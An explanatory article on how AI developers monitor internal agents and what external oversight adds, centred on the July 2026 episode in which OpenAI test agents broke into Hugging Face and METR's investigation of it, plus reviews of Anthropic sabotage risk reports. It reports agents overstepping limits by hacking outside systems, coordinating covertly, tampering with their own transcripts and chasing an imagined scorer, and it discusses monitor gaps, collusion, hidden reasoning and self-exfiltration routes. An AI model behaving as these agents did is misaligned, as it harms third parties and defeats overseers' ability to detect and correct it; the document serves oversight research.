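# External independent oversight of AI agents as a supplement to a developer's internal monitoring

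## How companies monitor their own AI agents, and what an outside check can add

External independent oversight of AI agents means that a body the developer does not control checks the agents or the systems that monitor them. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools (code, files, networks) to act over many steps with little human input. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use agents inside their own systems to write software, run experiments and help train later models. To watch these agents, they build and run their own monitors, which are automated checkers that are usually AI models themselves. If this monitoring fails, the failure may go unnoticed. Outside bodies have begun to provide a second check through incident investigations, government testing and assessments inside the companies' offices. How much these outside checks add depends on how the internal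 monitoring works and where it fails.

### What internal agents do

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internal agent may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Companies often relax the safeguards on internal systems. For example, Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Companies use them for research because a model that refuses is less useful to them.

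When a product is on public sale, users report faults, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors examine it. Outsiders get none of this information about a system's internal use. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably work out which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Most of what outsiders know about internal monitoring is therefore what developers choose to publish.

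In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used such publications, many of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, to reconstruct the controls of a generic developer whose coding agent works on the developer's software. They then searched the reconstruction for hazards using three methods from other safety-critical industries. They do not claim that any one company works exactly this way.

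### One transcript, from record to response

Suppose that an engineer asks an agent in the evening to find out why a set of software tests runs slowly, and then goes home. Around nine o'clock the agent opens a file of passwords that the task does not call for. (The case is invented; the pipeline is the one that Carlucci and colleagues describe.)

The company logs a transcript of the engineer's request, the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts), the commands it issued and their results. The later stages rely on this transcript, so nobody at those stages can judge an action that the logs miss.

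Next, a monitor reads the transcript and flags whatever looks suspicious. Carlucci and colleagues found two designs in the public record. In the first, which follows OpenAI's account, a single frontier model (a model near the limit of current capability) covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest is mostly bespoke or local set-ups. The second design, which follows Anthropic's account, has two monitors. One reads only what the agent wrote. The other also reads the prompt, and takes a larger sample of the riskiest kinds of traffic. In the password file case, the output-only monitor could not see what the engineer asked for. By August 2026, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that monitor was reading every extended-reasoning output from common agent set-ups.

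Monitors can raise far more flags than people can read. As a hypothetical example, if agents produced 100,000 harmless transcripts a week and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, the company would have 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic's reviewers read roughly thirty summaries a week, according to a figure cited by Carlucci and colleagues. A second automated stage therefore discards the large majority of the flags and summarizes the rest. In this example, it would have to discard about 97% of the flags while keeping the one for the password file.

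A small team then reads some of the remaining cases. It closes those that need no further work and escalates the others to someone with the duty and the power to act. OpenAI reported about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity over five months. The staff who receive them can undo what the agent did, patch a security hole or the monitor itself, change how the company trains the model, or make the incident public. In the invented case, they would presumably replace the passwords and check whether the agent had used the old ones.

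### Checks before an action and review afterwards

Every stage after the recording happens too late to stop the agent from opening the file. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by Jørgensen and Homewood for the research institute GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), uses the term "offline monitoring" for reviewing an agent's actions after it has carried them out, without intercepting them.

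Other controls apply before an agent's action takes effect. A company can keep a list of permitted commands and require human approval for anything else. A classifier can block a risky step during a highly autonomous run, and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, can make some actions impossible. Human reviewers also usually read an agent's code before it joins the shared codebase. Blocking checks can prevent harm, but they must work quickly, and each false alarm interrupts useful work. Reviewers who look at a session afterwards can consider all of it, but they may be too late to prevent harm.

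Human review can come long after the act in question. Carlucci and colleagues put the delay at about 30 minutes, counted from the end of the interaction. If the agent opens the password file at nine in the evening and the session runs until six in the morning, a reviewer who works to that standard sees the flag nine and a half hours after the act. The delay also weakens code review, because a colleague may approve the agent's changes before the monitor's score arrives. That approval then rests on the engineer's endorsement, the code and the agent's own explanation of it. One hazard the researchers list is that a correct order to shut down an agent comes only after the damage is done.

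### Where the pipeline can fail

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, sort the weaknesses of internal monitoring under coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review.

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a company monitors. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A coverage figure measures how much traffic is monitored, but the danger may be in the small remainder or in a category of work that the figure never included. Anthropic's August 2026 report also included an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

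Both companies have since widened their monitoring. OpenAI extended its requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its offline monitoring now covered "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Outsiders cannot tell from either statement what remains uncovered.

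Accuracy is how well a monitor distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones in the activity it covers. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag. Charnock and colleagues give an example from training, where Anthropic tested its monitoring on known reward hacks, tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitoring reliably caught around 90% of them, but a company can't run the same test on hacks that nobody has recognised yet.

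Even when the monitor correctly flags a transcript, a person may never read it. For example, the monitor could flag the transcript with the password file, and the second stage could then judge it harmless and drop it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summary and human-review stages, and that it occasionally updates its filters without measuring how many true cases the new version misses. Carlucci and colleagues describe another gap at the end of the pipeline. The published frameworks name an officer who can allow temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but they could find no one named as having the authority to pause or restrict a model. Each company may well have such a person, but an outsider can't tell from the documents, and a reviewer who needs an urgent decision has to know who it is.

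### What the published tests leave out

According to GovAI, Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks. Staff create transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take, then run the monitor on them. As far as GovAI is aware, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge from the published information how well either company's system works overall.

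Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts survive the later filters and reach a person. The difference can be large because losses compound at each stage. In a hypothetical example, a company monitors 95% of activity, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads, the filter passes on 90% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they receive. Reviewers then escalate 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69%, of all attacks. If the company published only the monitor's flag rate, it would correctly report 90%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, includes a related clarification, dated 10 April, that the company's red-teaming (its deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguard) had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

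OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that an outsider can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. For example, if ten of fifty harmful transcripts were blatant, employees might report only those ten, and a monitor that flagged the same ten would match them perfectly while catching only 20% of the harmful transcripts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's monitor is that bad, but the published comparison could not rule it out.

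GovAI asks companies to report four quantities:

- the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review;
- the fraction of those that reviewers escalate;
- the time between an attack and its detection.

Its fifth recommendation is that the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, since the second and third numbers mean little otherwise. This recommendation is the hardest to satisfy. A company that writes both the monitor and the attacks is badly placed to judge its own success, because neither will cover what its staff failed to imagine. Outsiders can write their own tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safeguards. Its *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) presents preliminary results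 from a prototype that measures whether monitors catch agents working on a side task.

### Single points of failure and common causes

A single point of failure is a component whose failure makes the whole safeguard fail. A monitor model that screens nearly all coding traffic comes close to this, because if it cannot recognise some kind of harmful act, the filter and the human team never receive the case. The standard remedy is a second check, which works only to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. When one cause defeats two or more checks at once, engineers call this a common-cause failure.

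Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways in which control over an AI agent could loosen inside a developer without anyone intending it. In their account, one set of policies governs the agent's permissions, the thresholds at which monitors raise an alert, and the rules for code review. Over months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The volume of agent-written code grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each change is reasonable by itself, but they all loosen control, and they all result from the same pressures (productivity, tiresome alerts, growing trust in the agent). The researchers call this correlated control drift. It lets a problem that one layer would once have stopped pass through every layer.

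In a second pattern, rationale-anchored review, the agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. Even a careful human reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it. Changing the model can also immediately open a gap in monitoring if the new agent behaves differently from the old one, to which the company calibrated its monitors. The researchers drew these patterns from public documents and have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. They say confirmation would require operational data that only the developers hold.

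An outside check can also miss harmful actions for the same reasons the internal monitor does, which reduces how many of the monitor's misses it catches. Suppose, with numbers chosen for convenience, that agents take 100 harmful actions and the internal monitor misses 10. If an outside evaluator checks the same activity and misses 20% of harmful actions, independently of the internal monitor, it finds 8 of the 10 and leaves 2 undetected.

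Now suppose that 5 of the 10 got past the internal monitor because the company's systems never recorded them, and that the evaluator reads the same records. The evaluator cannot catch those 5, and it misses 20% of the other 5, which is 1. Six harmful actions remain undetected, three times as many as before, even though the evaluator is just as skilled. In general, if *u* of the 10 are absent from the records, *u* + 0.2 × (10 − *u*) remain undetected.

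| Internal misses absent from the records | Found by the outside evaluator (average) | Still undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The formula can also be used to compare improvements. In this example, giving the evaluator more records helps more than making it more accurate. With five actions unrecorded, a perfect evaluator would still leave 5 undetected, only one fewer than before. An evaluator that still missed 20% of the actions it could see, but had its own data source showing three of the five unrecorded actions, would leave 3.6 undetected.

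The calculation generously assumes that the recorded actions the internal monitor missed are no harder than average for the evaluator to catch. They may be harder, since the internal monitor has already removed the easy ones. If the evaluator missed 3 of the 5 recorded actions instead of 1, the total left over would be 8 out of 10, and the second check would have added very little.

### Three kinds of independence

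An outside check may share the weaknesses of the internal one, depending on how it is independent. Technical independence means using different data or different models. Organisational independence means different people decide what to look at and whom to tell. Financial independence means the evaluator's income does not depend on what it finds. An evaluator can have any of these without the others, and each catches different failures.

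Other sources of data can fill gaps in coverage. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how, although the institute was monitoring its own test systems and no outsider took part. On 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of those systems through an anonymity network. Within minutes, staff began reviewing the agent's activity, and they found that it had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project. Because the alert came from network traffic, staff did not have to rely on the agent's transcripts, which might or might not have revealed the same problem.

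Other models can correct the internal monitor's mistakes to the extent that their blind spots differ from its own. Developers recognise the risk of relying on similar models. Carlucci and colleagues' reconstruction lists collusion between a monitor and the agent it watches as a known hazard, which could arise because both are frontier models of similar build. Using a model from another company reduces that risk, but someone has to measure by how much, since rival models may still make the same mistakes.

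Neither remedy helps much if the evaluator sees only part of the record. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions. Charnock and colleagues note that in one METR study, access to an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. What a company shows an outside evaluator therefore limits what the evaluator can find. An evaluator who receives only the company's summaries of flagged cases is in a still weaker position, unable to check the cases the filter didn't flag and reading the company's account of each flagged case before the evidence, much as the code reviewer reads the agent's account first.

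Organisational independence helps most with escalation and drift. People who do not answer to the developer's managers can ask why a category of work is exempt from monitoring, or how old the exceptions to the permissions are, and they can take an unwelcome answer to the board, a regulator or the public. They are also free of the pressure to ship products, which weakens controls over time. For this work they need figures over time, and Carlucci and colleagues suggest several that an auditor could use, including coverage, the delay between alert and intervention, and the volume of agent-written code relative to the capacity of its reviewers. Some of these would help an attacker if published in full, so the researchers propose publishing aggregate or redacted indicators and giving a designated auditor the complete data in confidence. Organisational independence does little for coverage unless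 the evaluators use it to demand better records, since even a fully independent team reading the company's own transcripts is still in the third row of the table.

Financial independence helps keep an evaluator's report unbiased, though it doesn't itself detect harmful actions. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to choose an easy test, soften a finding or give in to the client over wording, and readers would have no way of knowing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, take no payment that depends on their findings and keep editorial control of what they publish. In the illustration with five unrecorded actions, the evaluator finds 4 actions that the company had missed, but if it reports only 2 of them, 8 remain.

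## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the outside investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible only nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both long accounts of the break-in, appeared on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices on the METR investigation.

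### The test and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it ran the benchmark without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access but could download software packages from an internal repository shared with other agents.

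METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

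On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another in the shared repository. They also used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on a public page and passed them on. Early on 11 July, agents extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

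### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out, but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

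Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI describes these attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gives no indication that the alert would have come if the agents had not attacked its systems after 13 July.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's repository server during its own investigation. The two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

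Hugging Face's records came from its own servers, so they did not depend on what OpenAI had chosen to monitor. But Hugging Face was the victim, and it had those records only because the agents had already broken in.

### Why the internal monitoring raised no alarm

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that it had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitors on internal coding and did not run them on these evaluations. Such a monitor would have had plenty to flag in the agents' reasoning. METR found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One agent justified continuing the attack by citing an impossible task and "peers doing it".

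The absence of these monitors accounts for only part of the failure, because staff had seen earlier signs of trouble by other means:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The behaviour continued in later runs |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
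| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the repository, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the repository offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

The responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or appreciate its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the record as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

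OpenAI also treated the problem as a security hole when it made repairs on 5 and 6 July. It closed the route agents had used to gain control of the repository, but launched new agents with the same kind of impossible task and a fresh copy of the same software. Agents began messaging each other again within about a day of the restart. According to CyberScoop's coverage of the report, OpenAI has since concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) as of security.

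OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and METR did not check it as part of its investigation. A page also only brings the matter to a person's attention, which had already happened on 27 June.

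### What an average coverage figure hides

OpenAI's published figure, less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored, described internal coding, so the monitors could miss every evaluation without changing it.

Adding the evaluations to the total would help less than one might expect. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a million coding sessions in a month, of which it monitors 999,000, and 30,000 test runs, of which it monitors none. Suppose also that an average test run produces a hundred times as much text as a coding session, because test agents may work for days. (The numbers are invented, though METR did find that most of the transcripts it received were very long, often many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.) The company could then truthfully publish any of these figures:

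| What the company counts | Share monitored |
| --- | --- |
| Coding sessions | 99.9% |
| Coding sessions and test runs together | 97.0% |
| All the text that agents produce in both | 25.0% |
| Test runs | 0% |

Only the last row shows the gap. The 97% figure looks reassuring because coding sessions greatly outnumber test runs, and it would barely fall if the company doubled the number of unmonitored tests.

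An average also gives every session equal weight, regardless of what the agent can do and is likely to do. In July the unmonitored runs combined an unusually persistent model, tasks that called for hacking, and disabled safeguards. An outside reviewer would therefore need a list of every setting in which agents run, including training and testing, with the monitoring coverage and active safeguards for each. The reviewer would also need a way to check that the list is complete, such as comparing it with records of each team's computing use.

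### Who went in, and on what terms

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They planned to be on site from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August to settle questions about how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments. It invited them again for 15 and 16 August, when it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

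The agreement listed seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The two sides agreed that everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. METR also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

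OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered. Fortune, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), reports that it ran from 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the period excluded the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

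The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI provided it. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It values that use at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, and METR paraphrased others. METR states at the start of the report that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because METR could have withheld the statement if OpenAI had cut something important.

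METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI could cut text and decline to invite the investigators again. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice allowed the investigators to return for more data. Both points are fair. The investigators did not answer to OpenAI's managers and took no fee, but OpenAI controlled the questions, the period, the data and their future access.

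### How many agents took part, and why

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% took part.

METR gives the traffic on the board both as more than 70,000 messages and files and as 1.2 million entries. The first figure is the better measure of how much the agents communicated, because the board accepted only short entries and an agent that wanted to share a file had to split it into hundreds or thousands of them. METR identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, an average of about 179 per file. Once METR put the pieces back together, the 1.2 million entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus a remainder that it estimates at a few hundred files and a few thousand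 messages.

METR and OpenAI give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks. According to METR, agents on the board had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answer to any task, so most no longer needed a stolen solution. They did not submit these answers because, after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, and METR believes the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

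METR's evidence comes from the agents' reasoning text. An AI classifier sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When the classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence that most agents were mainly interested in the scorer is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact split.

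The right response depends on why agents break in. If they do it to steal answers, a company can guard the answers. That will not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to satisfy an imagined examiner, and the company would do better to remove impossible tasks and watch for signs that agents are stuck. OpenAI's own figure on unsolved tasks also supports this approach.

METR also searched the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. It found between three and six, but no agent warned one. Agents occasionally refused to take part or vetoed another agent's plan on ethical grounds, but they raised these objections only with other agents. A company cannot count on agents like these to report one another, even when they recognize in their own reasoning that the conduct is wrong.

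### What the investigators inherited from OpenAI's records

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could no longer use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not rerun the situation with one feature changed, for example by telling an agent how scoring worked and seeing whether it still attacked.

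METR also depended on OpenAI's selection of transcripts. For the first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That kind of search is useful for studying how an attack unfolded, but not for learning how many agents stayed out of it, since those agents would leave fewer signs. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, which overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. With the wider set, METR corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, it had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

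To estimate how much was still missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts lacked small portions, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased them, and some ended early. The test was useful because it compared two kinds of record, but OpenAI held both, and the sample did not include messages that agents sent through other channels. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, though it suspects that some outside process ended them.

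False records are worse than missing ones because an investigator may rely on them, whereas missing records leave gaps an investigator can look for. METR found that agents had interfered with about 7% of the transcripts (at least 96), leaving places where the record did not match what the agent had done. All of these cases were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler alterations and found none, but it acknowledges that a sufficiently good one might be undetectable from the transcript alone.

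OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found the mismatches in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read different logs from the transcripts METR received, but neither report settles this, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. This matters for future monitoring because a monitor that reads an altered transcript will judge actions that never took place.

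On several points METR could only cite an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true. For example, OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts and that METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. Hugging Face's published date for cutting off the attackers, 13 July, matched the transcripts, which gave METR a little outside corroboration. A fuller comparison with Hugging Face's server logs could have tested OpenAI's records much more rigorously, because the agents' actions left traces in both companies' systems.

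The analysis had a similar weakness. The three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

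In a more troubling case, an agent in the attack submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the action. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but it says it could not rule out deception by its analysis agents and is not confident that it would have noticed any.

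Using the same model creates a possible common-cause failure. If GPT-5.6 Sol tends to interpret such conduct charitably, that could affect both the agents under investigation and those investigating them. Commenters on LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another company's model, and the report does not say whether OpenAI would have allowed it. Running even a sample of the transcripts through an unrelated model would have given some indication of the size of the problem. METR says an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

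### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after the first alert and blocked the benchmark on 20 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then began rebuilding its research environment so that one compromised service would no longer open a path to the internet. High-risk agents must now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network restrictions.

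OpenAI wants its extended chain-of-thought monitoring to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

This rule reverses the default on 27 June, when the staff on call confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, a severe alert that turned out to be real would require a pause. However, the 30-minute rule applies to the chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI is still writing a protocol for other signals that will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause. Specifying who may order a pause would fill a gap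 that Carlucci and colleagues had found in companies' published frameworks.

OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the repairs. The security company CrowdStrike also helped validate key findings and identify improvements, but as an adviser retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to assess the repairs. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents behaved, but must rely mainly on OpenAI's own assurance that its new monitoring would catch such behavior.

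### Other incidents that surfaced late

Anthropic had a comparable delay. On 30 July it disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). As at OpenAI, the agents were being tested, not doing ordinary work for the company. Such tests measure how dangerous a model is, often with its safeguards reduced, so a mistake in isolating the test can expose outsiders to the model when it is least restrained.

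METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask what drove the agents' behaviour and how training and working conditions had produced it, and independent researchers would ideally do this work or at least review it. The OpenAI investigation answered much of the first question for a single week, but the agreement excluded the second. A shared log would also have to record how each incident was discovered, so that people could compare how often a company's own monitors found the problem with how often it came to light through an outage, a victim or chance.

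## Outside reviews of a company's written safety argument

A document review starts from the developer's own argument that its agents are safe, whereas METR's investigation at OpenAI started from records of what agents had done. The document is usually a safety case (a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) or a risk report that serves the same purpose. The company gives reviewers the argument and its evidence, and the reviewers ask staff questions and then publish an assessment. They do not run the model, test the monitors or search the logs, so this is the least intrusive form of external oversight.

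### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

The first example of the form is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which deals with the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic examined nine routes to such a catastrophe, including a model that poisons the training data of its successors and one that copies itself out of the company's control. Three general claims supported the conclusion on every route:

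- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

From 20 August 2025, a small METR team had the unredacted draft and the version Anthropic planned to publish. Anthropic also shared a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence for its conclusion that Opus 4 fell below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

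METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to act on them without writing them down, and a monitor that reads the reasoning will then detect fewer of them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have discovered this from the draft.

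To check whether the other answers were true, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's, but a single interview offers little protection against a wrong answer.

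METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two, objecting mainly to the second. Anthropic had argued that a model with a hidden motive would need a strategy for hiding it, and that Opus 4 was too weak to devise one without writing out its reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because training could have made it habitually silent about such motives. Opus 4 might also be able to recognise a test without written reasoning, in which case it could behave well in Anthropic's alignment tests and differently elsewhere. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was so limited, so the objection becomes stronger as models improve.

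METR also found a gap in the evidence because Anthropic had not explained how it judged how hard it would be for a model to sabotage its safety research or poison its training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR noted that without any, even current models might conceivably succeed.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed some problems in its text and answered others in private, and METR added a few new issues. The exchange improved Anthropic's report, but readers of the published review cannot see everything that was wrong with the report's first draft.

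Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR judged them small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. At METR's request, Anthropic added a public description of some of the information it had cut about differences between its models. METR's agreement that the report also covers Opus 4.1 still relies on redacted information. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer models. Anthropic read the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing.

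### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR published separate reviews of the original and revised drafts, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original in its summary of the two.

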